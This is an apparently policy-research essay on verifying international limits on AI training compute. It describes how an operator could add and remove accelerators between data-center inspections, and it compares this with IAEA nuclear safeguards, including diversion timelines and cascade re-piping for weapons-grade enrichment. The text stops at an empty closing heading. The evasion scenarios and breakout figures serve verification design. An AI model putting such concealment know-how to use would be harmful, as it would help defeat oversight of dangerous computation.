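# Temporary hardware changes at declared AI data centers between inspections

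## What is declared, what is inspected and what can change between visits

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a new AI system. These drafts rely largely on controlling the specialized chips needed for training. States would declare the data centers that house the chips, and inspectors would visit to check the declarations. If inspectors visit only at intervals, an operator could bring in extra chips after one visit, run a prohibited computation and remove the chips before the next, so inspectors would find that the data center matched its declaration each time.

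### Accelerators, training and the limit on FLOP

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has the computing speed of 10,000 H100s, whichever accelerators it uses. Operators often mount eight accelerators in a server and stack the servers in racks. A cluster is a group of accelerators joined by a network fast enough for them to share one computation.

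A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions or trillions of them in the largest models. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The accelerators process a batch of data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly and repeat with the next batch. Inference, or running the finished model, uses the weights without changing them, for example to answer questions or write code. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months and needs a very fast network because the chips constantly exchange results. Inference splits into separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most accelerators that can do either training or inference can do both. An inspector therefore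 cannot tell from the chips alone whether an operator is training a model or running one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would rather restrict models by what the models can do. Nobody can predict that with confidence before training, so they fall back on the amount of computation, which is easier to define and measure. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and the size of a training run is a total:

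total FLOP = number of accelerators × operations per second of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Their worked example assumes 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed and calculating with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These chips would need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,600 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

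*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit on total FLOP, at values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any FLOP limit would have to fall over time, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

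Two of the four proposals also cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Inspectors can check a cap on speed in one visit by counting chips. A cap on total computation is harder to check because the total builds up over days or months, and a chip count gives only the speed available on the day of the visit. To estimate the total, inspectors have to know or assume that the same chips were there on all the other days.

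None of these drafts binds any state, and as of late November 2026 there is no public sign of a binding international agreement that provides for inspections of AI data centers. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking, but the experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the talks to lead to comprehensive governance. The AI result that the US Treasury secretary reported from the leaders' November meeting concerned military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The White House accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor.

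### The declaration and the visit

A declaration has to be detailed enough for an inspector to notice a difference. For every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues would have states register the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Inspectors who want to notice added hardware would need more than a list of chips, and a full declaration would plausibly cover these items:

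| Declared item | What inspectors set against it |
|---|---|
| Number, type and serial numbers of accelerators | A count, rack by rack, with serial numbers read from the chips or servers |
| Layout: halls, rack positions, empty space | A walk through the building with the rack map |
| Power and cooling, including unused capacity | Transformers, meters and the cooling plant |
| Network inside the cluster and to the outside | Switches and cabling |
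| Permitted use, such as running existing models | The operator's records and any monitoring data |

Nuclear inspectors make a comparable check, design information verification, throughout the life of a plant.

The declared power capacity limits how much hardware an operator can add. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. Eight thousand extra H100s would therefore need more than 10 megawatts and matching cooling. A building without that much spare capacity could not support them unless the operator added transformers and chillers, which are much harder than servers to remove before the next visit.

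Replacing chips gets around this limit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, accelerators three years newer than the declared ones would do roughly four times the work on the same electricity, with the same number of chips in the racks. Inspectors who counted the chips without checking their type would miss the change, even if they visited while it was under way.

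The closest existing practice is the enforcement of US export controls on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an on-site inspection could work. The company would first hand over an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map and its shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, review the asset databases and test whether the equipment works. The United States already requires one class of foreign buyer, the Data Center Validated End Users, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

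Export inspectors look for chips that should be in the building but may be gone. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replica servers, complete with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. An inspector checking compliance with a training limit looks instead for chips that should not be there. A random sample from the operator's own list cannot reveal a chip the operator left off it, so the inspector has to search every rack and the storerooms too. Cheating is also easier in this case, because an operator who removes the extra chips before a visit can leave the racks empty instead of filling them with replicas.

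Some hardware moves in and out of any data center for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace 45 a year. Repairs can therefore explain a few crates at the loading dock, but not a thousand servers. Upgrades and expansions could explain that many, so an agreement would have to require advance notice of them.

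An inspecting body could start physical inspections at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, also rates inspections as deployable now, but as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose to avoid gaps in monitoring by giving inspectors ongoing access to the chips from the start. If a state refuses a permanent foreign presence, or the inspecting body has more sites than staff, inspectors can only visit periodically.

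### A change between two visits

Suppose a state has declared a data center with 2,000 H100s for running existing models, in a building whose power and cooling could serve 10,000. In March inspectors count the racks, read the serial numbers and find that everything matches the declaration. A week later trucks deliver 8,000 accelerators, already mounted in 1,000 servers. Technicians slide the servers into empty racks, connect them to power, cooling and a network fast enough for training, and test the cluster. The operator trains a model above the agreed limit, copies the weights to storage elsewhere and sends the 1,000 servers away. In September the inspectors return and find 2,000 H100s with the right serial numbers.

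The exposure window is the period when inspectors would find the added hardware on site, from the first delivery to the last departure. On any other day, they would find the data center in its declared state. Part of the window is changeover time, when technicians are installing or removing equipment and no training takes place.

The restoration would probably leave some evidence. The electricity meter would have recorded higher use for a while, and drivers and technicians would remember what they had handled. But an inspector who only compares the equipment in the hall with the list would not examine this evidence.

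The operator also needs 8,000 accelerators that are not being counted elsewhere. They could come from another declared site, whose own count would be wrong while they were away, or from chips that the state never reported. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large such a hidden stock could be, starting from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which analysts have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a rough bound from public sources, and good chip tracking would shrink it, but the 8,000 chips in the example are less than one per cent of it.

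### Hidden sites and undeclared training

A state with 8,000 unreported accelerators could also run them in an undeclared building. This is a different violation, and inspectors would first have to find the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such capacity "dark compute" and examines whether a state could place it under the sea. On land, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that analysts with satellite images can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly by their cooling plant. At a tenth of that size, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a hotel. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it actively concealed it.

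Their analysis also suggests why a cheat might prefer a declared building. Crated accelerators draw no power and give off no heat, so a warehouse full of them lacks the signs that reveal a large data center. Those signs appear when the chips run, but a declared data center already has the power line, the chillers and an accepted reason for both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a related strategy in which a state does restricted research in small secret data centers, then uses its large monitored clusters for the main training run because that run needs so much computation.

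An operator can also break the limit without moving any hardware, by training a new model on declared chips that are supposed to be running existing models. The chip count stays correct throughout the violation, so even a resident inspector with a perfect list of serial numbers would see nothing wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of accounting for how known data centers are used from that of making sure no hidden ones exist. For the first task, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed, and Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies for supplying it still need to be built or seriously tested.

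A temporary hardware change lies between these cases. The building is on the register but the chips are not, and an ordinary count would expose the violation if inspectors did it while the change was in place. Inspectors can therefore make progress against it with simple measures: more frequent visits, unannounced visits or some record of the days in between.

### The building returns to its earlier state, the model remains

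If an operator built a permanent extra hall, a late inspection would still find it, and the inspecting body could demand that the operator switch it off. If the operator instead added servers temporarily and removed them before the inspection, the building would be as it was before, but the operator would still have the model trained on them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive, and every copy works as well as the original. The operator could run the new model on the 2,000 declared accelerators, whose permitted use is running models.

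Scher and colleagues accept this limit for models whose weights are already public when an agreement begins. They see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, and restrict only large-scale further training. MIRI considers it difficult but perhaps possible to monitor every copy of a model if its owners keep the weights secure in a few data centers. The owner of a forbidden model would have a strong incentive not to cooperate with this arrangement.

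Inspectors of AI data centers lack a kind of evidence that nuclear inspectors have. When someone diverts nuclear material from a declared stock, a later inventory can reveal the loss. A training run uses electricity and time, but no declared item is missing afterwards. Other evidence might still prove the violation months later, and the prospect of penalties might deter some operators. But to stop a run before the model is finished, inspectors have to arrive, or receive a warning from their instruments, while the added accelerators are still in the racks.

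## How nuclear inspectors set visit frequency by conversion time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, decides how often to visit by estimating how fast a state could turn nuclear material into the parts of a bomb. If that takes about three months for used reactor fuel, inspectors who check the fuel every three months should notice a loss by about the time the parts are ready. An AI agreement could similarly base the frequency of visits on the time an operator needs to install accelerators, train a model and remove the hardware.

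### From a quantity of material to a schedule of visits

The IAEA calls its inspections and related checks safeguards. Under the standard agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, inspectors must be able to make a timely detection if a significant quantity of nuclear material is diverted from peaceful use. The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant quantity". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for both in 1977. The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and later put them in its glossary.

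A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Cochran considers the IAEA's amounts about eight times too high for a competent bomb maker.

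Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining, while an oxide needs chemical treatment first. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and a reprocessing plant has to separate the plutonium from it. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, needs further enrichment. The table lists the glossary's conversion times alongside the IAEA's traditional timeliness goals, which Cochran quotes from the previous edition.

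| Starting material | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated (used) fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

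Two steps connect the middle column to the right-hand one. The first is detection time, which the previous edition defined as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. It was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. The second step is the timeliness goal. In a guide to safeguards at different kinds of plant, the IAEA (1985) explains that planners derive the goal by adapting the detection time to plant conditions and available resources. The goal then determines how often inspectors verify the inventory, examine seals or review camera film.

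Suppose a store holds 8 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The conversion time is one to three weeks and the goal is to detect a loss within one month, so inspectors check the store about twelve times a year. If the operator removes the plutonium the day after a visit, it will still be missing at the next one, and inspectors will find the loss about a month after it happened. The interval between visits is therefore the longest possible delay in detection. In a data center the interval gives no such guarantee, because the operator could install extra servers after one visit and remove them before the next.

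The monthly and quarterly goals are meant for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors look for protracted diversion when the operator closes the books, usually once a year, by comparing the material listed in the records with what is physically there. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) therefore gives two deadlines for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium: one month after an abrupt diversion, and one year after the start of a protracted one.

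At plants that handle powders and liquids, measurement errors can hide a slow loss. Kuperman and colleagues consider a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent. Inspectors relying on accounting alone would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Fuel assemblies are much easier to account for because inspectors can identify and count them one by one, and the IAEA normally expects the count to match the books exactly. Inspectors could also count accelerators individually by serial number, so measurement error would be a minor problem at data centers.

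### The assumption that everything else is ready

The conversion times in the table are short partly because the IAEA assumes that all the plants for converting the material and manufacturing the parts already exist. It also assumes that workers have tested the processes, for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute material, and have built, assembled and tested the bomb's non-nuclear components. The times exclude transporting the diverted material to the conversion plant and assembling the bomb.

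Inspectors who assume that a state already has a hidden reprocessing plant have to plan for the weeks of processing and machining. If they could be sure that the state had yet to build one, they could add several months. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which Cochran cites, concluded that a state could build a small, crude plant in four to six months and produce the first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week after starting it up.

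Cochran finds the IAEA's conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal reasonable and checks it against the Hiroshima bomb. From production and shipping records, he estimates that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less in July 1945. The rest of the weapon was ready by then, as the IAEA assumes in its estimate.

Inspectors plan for the worst case because they cannot tell from a visit to a declared plant whether the state has a secret workshop elsewhere. The IAEA's 1985 guide compares this with airport security, where staff check every bag as though it might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger. A body inspecting AI data centers that reasoned the same way would assume that the operator had the accelerators in crates, the racks wired, the data prepared and the training software tested before the first truck arrived. It would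 count only installation, training and removal towards the time available for detection, however many months the preparation took.

### Keeping the plant as the state described it

A schedule based on the material in a plant can fail if the operator changes the plant. A new pipe might let material bypass a measuring point, and added equipment might produce something the state never declared. The IAEA therefore also checks the plant itself.

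The state first fills in a design information questionnaire describing the plant's layout, flow of nuclear material and accounting procedures. For a new plant, it must do this as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. IAEA staff examine the answers and draw up an essential equipment list, which covers the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs to operate and that could affect its capabilities or inventory. In design information verification, inspectors visit the plant and compare it with the state's description. The state must send an updated questionnaire whenever it plans a modification that matters for safeguards or significantly changes the plant's design or operation.

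The duty to report lets inspectors act on an undeclared change without first proving that any material is missing. The glossary counts such a change as a possible anomaly, a sign that might point to diversion or misuse. The 1985 guide goes further and treats a significant change without prior notice as self-evident grounds for action, including a report to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Under a similar rule for data centers, a thousand undeclared servers would be a violation even if nobody could establish what they had computed. The corresponding equipment list might include rack positions, network switches, transformers and cooling plant.

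Design information verification still checks a facility only as it is on the day of the visit. In one example of misuse from the glossary, which resembles the temporary installation of accelerators, an operator puts undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and then removes it. All the declared fuel is present before and after, so an inventory of it would balance. Inspectors have to see the extra uranium while it is in the reactor or find other evidence that it was there. Enrichment plants pose a similar problem because operators can reconfigure and then restore them, and the IAEA has added visits to these plants at unpredictable times.

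### A month for inspectors, ten days for the bomb maker

The IAEA's detection time goal for the most sensitive material is about three times as long as the material's conversion time. An operator who took highly enriched uranium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish bomb parts by about day 10, and inspectors would discover the loss around day 30. Cochran calls this puzzling, since the IAEA's own definition ties detection time to conversion time.

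Cochran also questions the three-month goal for used fuel. A state that already operates a reprocessing plant has separated plutonium on site and could take some of that instead of starting from used fuel, so its conversion time would be one to three weeks. He estimates that at some large commercial plants, a state could remove a significant quantity in about a month without exceeding the normal margin of measurement error.

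Inspectors have visited less often than even these goals imply, which Cochran attributes to limited resources and resistance from member states. Safeguards agreements set a ceiling on inspection effort, and the IAEA negotiates a lower figure with each state. According to the 1985 guide, the ceilings for 1982 totaled about 43,000 person-days, and the negotiated effort was roughly a quarter of that.

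Weekly visits would remove the mismatch in theory, but they would not answer Cochran's other objection, that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. A week would not be enough time for IAEA staff to write their report, for the Board of Governors to consider it and for the matter to reach the UN Security Council. The operator also could not do a full inventory of a large plant every week and still run it, since each inventory takes about a week, including the cleaning of equipment, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

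The case for the existing goals rests largely on deterrence. The standard agreement aims both to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. The 1985 guide describes the numerical goals as guidelines rather than rigid requirements. A state planning a diversion cannot be sure that its first attempt will take only ten days, and it cannot rule out an early visit, since the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. Even if everything goes well, the state faces exposure within weeks, when it may have only one bomb. According to the 2022 glossary, deterrence cannot really be quantified, but it is expected to grow with the inspectors' ability to detect a diversion.

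This is a reasonable defence of monthly plutonium checks, because inspectors can still discover a diversion after it has happened. It gives less support to monthly data center checks, because an operator who knows the dates and finishes before the next visit may never be caught. The visits deter such an operator only if they could come at an inconvenient time or if some record of the days between visits survives.

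### Iraq's plan for its reactor fuel

In 1990 Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors were checking the highly enriched uranium fuel it kept under safeguards at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. The fuel was for reactors supplied by the Soviet Union and France. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. In mid-August, according to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, the leadership ordered this fuel diverted, aiming to build a bomb within six months. Iraqi officials later confirmed the crash program in talks with the IAEA.

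*Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the amounts of uranium-235 given in IAEA reports. The unused fuel contained about 12.6 kilograms, half a significant quantity, and irradiated material held another 35.6 kilograms. Iraq planned to extract the uranium chemically, enrich part of it further in a specially built set of 50 centrifuges and convert it to metal.

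According to the London Review of Books (1991), inspectors came every six months and made their last pre-war visit in November 1990, after which the IAEA reported no evidence of diversion. The traditional goals would have called for a check every three months for the irradiated material alone. The six-month interval comes from a magazine, not the IAEA's own reports, so it is less certain than the order and the quantities.

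With visits six months apart, the next one would have fallen around May 1991. Iraq's original target for finishing a bomb was mid-February, about three months earlier. But the program was several months behind when Allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991, and Albright judges that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of the year. The FAS summary gives a later date, with enough uranium for one low-yield bomb by the end of 1991 and, by the Iraqi scientists' own estimate, no assembled device before the end of 1992. On any of these revised dates, a visit in May would have revealed missing fuel before the bomb was ready.

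The bombing destroyed the fuel-processing equipment just as Iraq was ready to start using it. After the war, inspectors quickly located most of the safeguarded material at Tuwaitha, according to the IAEA *Bulletin*. The agency later found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in producing a nuclear weapon (Dillon 2002, *L'AIEA en Iraq*). But outsiders learned of the crash program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons program, defected in August 1995.

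Iraq was much slower than the conversion times in the table because it still had to build the centrifuges and finish its bomb design. A better-prepared state could have succeeded in the same gap between inspections. The case is also evidence against relying on deterrence alone, because a government in crisis gave the order even though it expected an inspection in the spring.

### Schedules fitted to each state

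Iraq had also run a large secret enrichment program outside its declared sites. After discoveries like this in the early 1990s, the IAEA began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Until then it had concentrated on declared plants. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, set the frequency and intensity of checks for each type of plant. These rules were the same for every state because the IAEA assumed that any state might have the hidden means to convert diverted material.

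In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a state has one in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in the country, the IAEA can conclude, as it first did in 1999, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The assumption that a secret plant is ready to use is less plausible for such a state, so the IAEA can accept a longer detection time and check some plants less often.

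The IAEA now draws up separate plans, called state-level approaches, for individual states. For a state with full safeguards, analysts map the steps by which it could acquire one significant quantity in metal form, such as taking used fuel, reprocessing it at a declared plant and making metal at a secret one. They set a target for each step, for example a required probability of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within a certain period, and choose the type and frequency of checks to meet it. They also consider the state's technical capabilities, its cooperation with inspectors and practical matters such as whether short-notice inspections are possible.

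Kuperman and colleagues welcome the less predictable inspections and the search for hidden plants, but object to relaxing checks at declared plants in return. The exchange is safe only if the IAEA can find every secret plant in the country and the state cannot send the material abroad for processing. They doubt that either condition holds.

An AI agreement could offer the same exchange: inspectors could visit data centers less often in states that can account for all their accelerators. They would then have grounds to believe that the state had no hidden stock to install between visits. They could hardly conclude this today about any state with a large AI industry, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect many frontier AI chips to be unaccounted for worldwide.

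## Enrichment plants that can be reconfigured and restored

The operator of a plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can reconnect the machines to enrich it for a bomb, then restore the original connections before the next scheduled visit. The IAEA makes unpredictable visits to catch such a change while it is in place, but large modern plants could make bomb material so quickly that some safeguards researchers also want them monitored with instruments between visits.

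### How a centrifuge plant enriches uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while typical reactor fuel contains up to about 5 per cent. In a centrifuge plant, uranium hexafluoride gas flows through fast-spinning cylinders. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the axis. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in stages to form a cascade, and each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Separative work measures how much separation a plant performs. Its units are kilograms or tonnes, but they measure effort, not an amount of uranium.

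*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates how much of this effort a bomb requires. Under ideal conditions, producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes from uranium already enriched to 5 per cent. An operator making ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about three quarters of the work for a bomb without breaking any rule.

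### Weapons-grade uranium from one unit of eight

The Princeton study uses the example of a plant that performs 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. The plant has eight units, each with ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges. Pipes connect each unit's cascades to stations where workers attach cylinders to feed gas in or collect what comes out.

In the study's main scenario, the operator re-pipes only one of the eight units. The other seven still enrich natural uranium to 5 per cent, but their output now feeds the changed unit. Nine of that unit's ten cascades raise the enrichment to about 34 per cent, and the tenth raises it to 94 per cent. A cascade takes in 11.2 kilograms of uranium for each kilogram of product, so the tenth can handle everything the other nine produce.

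| Cascades | Uranium-235 in the feed | In the product | In the leftover gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the seven unchanged units | 0.71% | 5.05% | 0.29% |
| Nine in the changed unit | 5.05% | 33.6% | 2.26% |
| The tenth in the changed unit | 33.6% | 94.0% | 27.7% |

This arrangement could produce 12 significant quantities a month for as long as natural uranium kept arriving. If the operator had also stored ten days of the seven units' earlier output, the total would rise to 17 a month, or about one every two days. Re-piping all eight units would be faster at first, producing 13 significant quantities in three days, but production would then stop because the operator would have used up a month's stock of 5 per cent uranium. In either case the product would still be a compound, and the IAEA's conversion times imply that the state would need another one to three weeks to turn it into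 metal bomb parts.

Goldston and colleagues conclude that an operator could perhaps re-pipe the unit, bring it to its new working state and make the first significant quantity within days. They calculated only part of that time. In their model, the gas in the re-piped cascades settles quickly at its new enrichment levels, assuming that each centrifuge and its piping together hold 20 grams of uranium. They expect re-piping and installing new feed and collection stations to take considerably longer, but they do not estimate how long. The exposure window at a real plant would depend heavily on how long that work takes.

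The amount of stored 5 per cent uranium matters almost as much. In the scenarios that rely on stored uranium alone, doubling the stock doubles the output. The study also assumes that an operator in a hurry collects the leftover gas from the changed cascades instead of feeding it back in. This wastes so much material that production runs at about half the ideal rate, and a given stock yields only a sixth of the ideal amount. The result is therefore not the theoretical worst case, though Goldston and colleagues present their scenarios only as a qualitative guide to the timing.

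Walker and Goldston (2017), in a similarly titled journal article, simulated misuse step by step, including the period before production becomes steady. They too found that timely detection at large plants is challenging. In *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, Goldston (2025) still describes it as very difficult to verify that enrichment is purely peaceful.

### Entry at two hours' notice

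Inspectors can most easily recognize a re-piped cascade by looking at it, but states that own centrifuge technology have good reasons to keep outsiders away. Visitors might learn commercial secrets or details that would help another country build a plant. In November 1980, six of these states (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to find an acceptable form of access.

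In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), an American contribution to the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures and judged 84 of them practicable. One idea was for plant staff to carry sealed radiation detectors around the sensitive area while inspectors stayed outside. Gordon and colleagues rated this approach the most technically difficult, because inspectors would have to verify remotely where each detector was and whether the staff were using it correctly.

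The project settled in 1983 on limited frequency unannounced access. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that the participants considered it the best solution for commercial plants in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during an announced routine visit or after arriving without warning.

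According to Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, the project expected inspectors to enter the cascade halls 4 to 12 times a year and visit the rest of the plant 12 to 15 times. These figures applied to plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, a quarter the size of the Princeton example. The paper includes no calculation deriving them from the time an operator needs to re-pipe a cascade. Twelve cascade-hall visits a year would fit the IAEA's goal of detecting the production of highly enriched uranium within a month, but four would leave average gaps of three months.

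Inside the hall, inspectors look for undeclared cylinders and for cascades connected in series. They compare the piping with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a sealed enclosure because they show sensitive details (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). They can also measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe wall. The Hexapartite participants wanted this measurement to give only a pass or fail, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. Some countries do not allow these visits at night, on weekends or on holidays, so operators there know that no inspectors will come at those times.

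Two hours is also enough time to disconnect a cylinder and move it out of sight. Boyer and colleagues therefore propose cameras at the feed and collection stations, which the IAEA could switch on as soon as it announced a visit. They also propose that the operator record every cylinder movement, almost as it happens, in a tamper-resistant computer they call a mailbox. Inspectors would arrive on random days and compare the entries with the cylinders they found, so the operator would have to commit to each day's record before knowing whether anyone would check it.

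Even unannounced visits are useful only if the forbidden activity lasts long enough for one to occur during it. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, judge that such visits can work against bomb-grade production only if the operator needs some 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which they consider likely only at small plants. The Princeton figures suggest that even a small plant may be too fast if it has enough enriched uranium in store. In the Princeton calculation, a 500-tonne plant with a month's output on hand could make 1.7 significant quantities in three days once the operator had re-piped it.

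### The undeclared change at Fordow

During an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, inspectors found that Iran had changed how two cascades were connected to each other without telling the IAEA (Murphy, *IAEA Chides Iran for Undeclared Change to Fordow Uranium Enrichment Setup*, Reuters, 1 February 2023). The cascades used IR-6 centrifuges and were enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA criticized Iran, saying the failure to inform it was inconsistent with the country's safeguards obligations.

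The visit took place while the new connections were still in place. One success is not enough to estimate how often such visits work, because changes that an operator reverses before a visit are never recorded.

### Instruments for the days between visits

Goldston and colleagues want unattended instruments because an operator who needs only days could finish between two surprise visits. They start from three devices that other researchers had proposed for the same example plant:

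- Enrichment monitors on the main pipes of each unit. A radiation detector measures the uranium-235 in the gas, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas, so the monitor can calculate the enrichment. The plant would need 24 of them, and the IAEA was beginning to deploy this type in 2016.
- Scales under the cylinders at the feed and collection stations. Combined with the enrichment readings, they show almost immediately whether as much uranium leaves a unit as enters it.
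- Stations that weigh each cylinder and measure its neutrons when it arrives at the plant or before it leaves.

To re-pipe a unit, an operator would have to stop the normal flow through its main pipes, and these devices would register the interruption. But the scales belong to the operator, so Goldston and colleagues recommend adding flow meters sealed by the IAEA.

The operator could defeat these measures by telling the IAEA that the unit was shut for maintenance. That would plausibly explain why the flow had stopped, and if shutdowns were frequent, inspectors could not easily visit every time. The study therefore adds instruments to detect the re-piping itself. Remote seals could show whether workers had opened the sampling ports useful for connecting cascades. Cameras with change-detection software could report altered pipes without transmitting pictures of them. The study also considers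 robots that would patrol with neutron detectors to look for hidden cylinders. The robots would also report if staff kept them out of an area they normally entered.

To protect commercial secrets, each instrument would transmit very little data, perhaps two bits every six hours. One bit would show whether the instrument was working, and the other would signal either normal operation or a need for human verification. If several independent instruments signaled a need for verification, the IAEA could use its right of entry at two hours' notice.

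This only works if false alarms are extremely rare. The 24 enrichment monitors alone would send about 35,000 messages a year on this schedule. One false alarm in every 10,000 messages would bring inspectors to the plant unnecessarily three or four times a year, and other instruments would add more false alarms. Goldston and colleagues accept that operators need something in return, and suggest that the IAEA could release finished cylinders for shipment without waiting for an inspector.

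In the Los Alamos paper, Boyer and colleagues consider a similar system of colored status lights. They note that inspectors who receive only a green light have no data to confirm that the instruments carried out the checks. If a breakdown left inspectors without data for a week at a plant with a capacity of 9,000 tonnes of separative work a year, more than 16 significant quantities of ordinary low-enriched product could pass through unverified. Boyer and colleagues therefore set a week as the longest outage that inspectors could tolerate at a large plant, and a month at a small one.

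### What carries over to data centers

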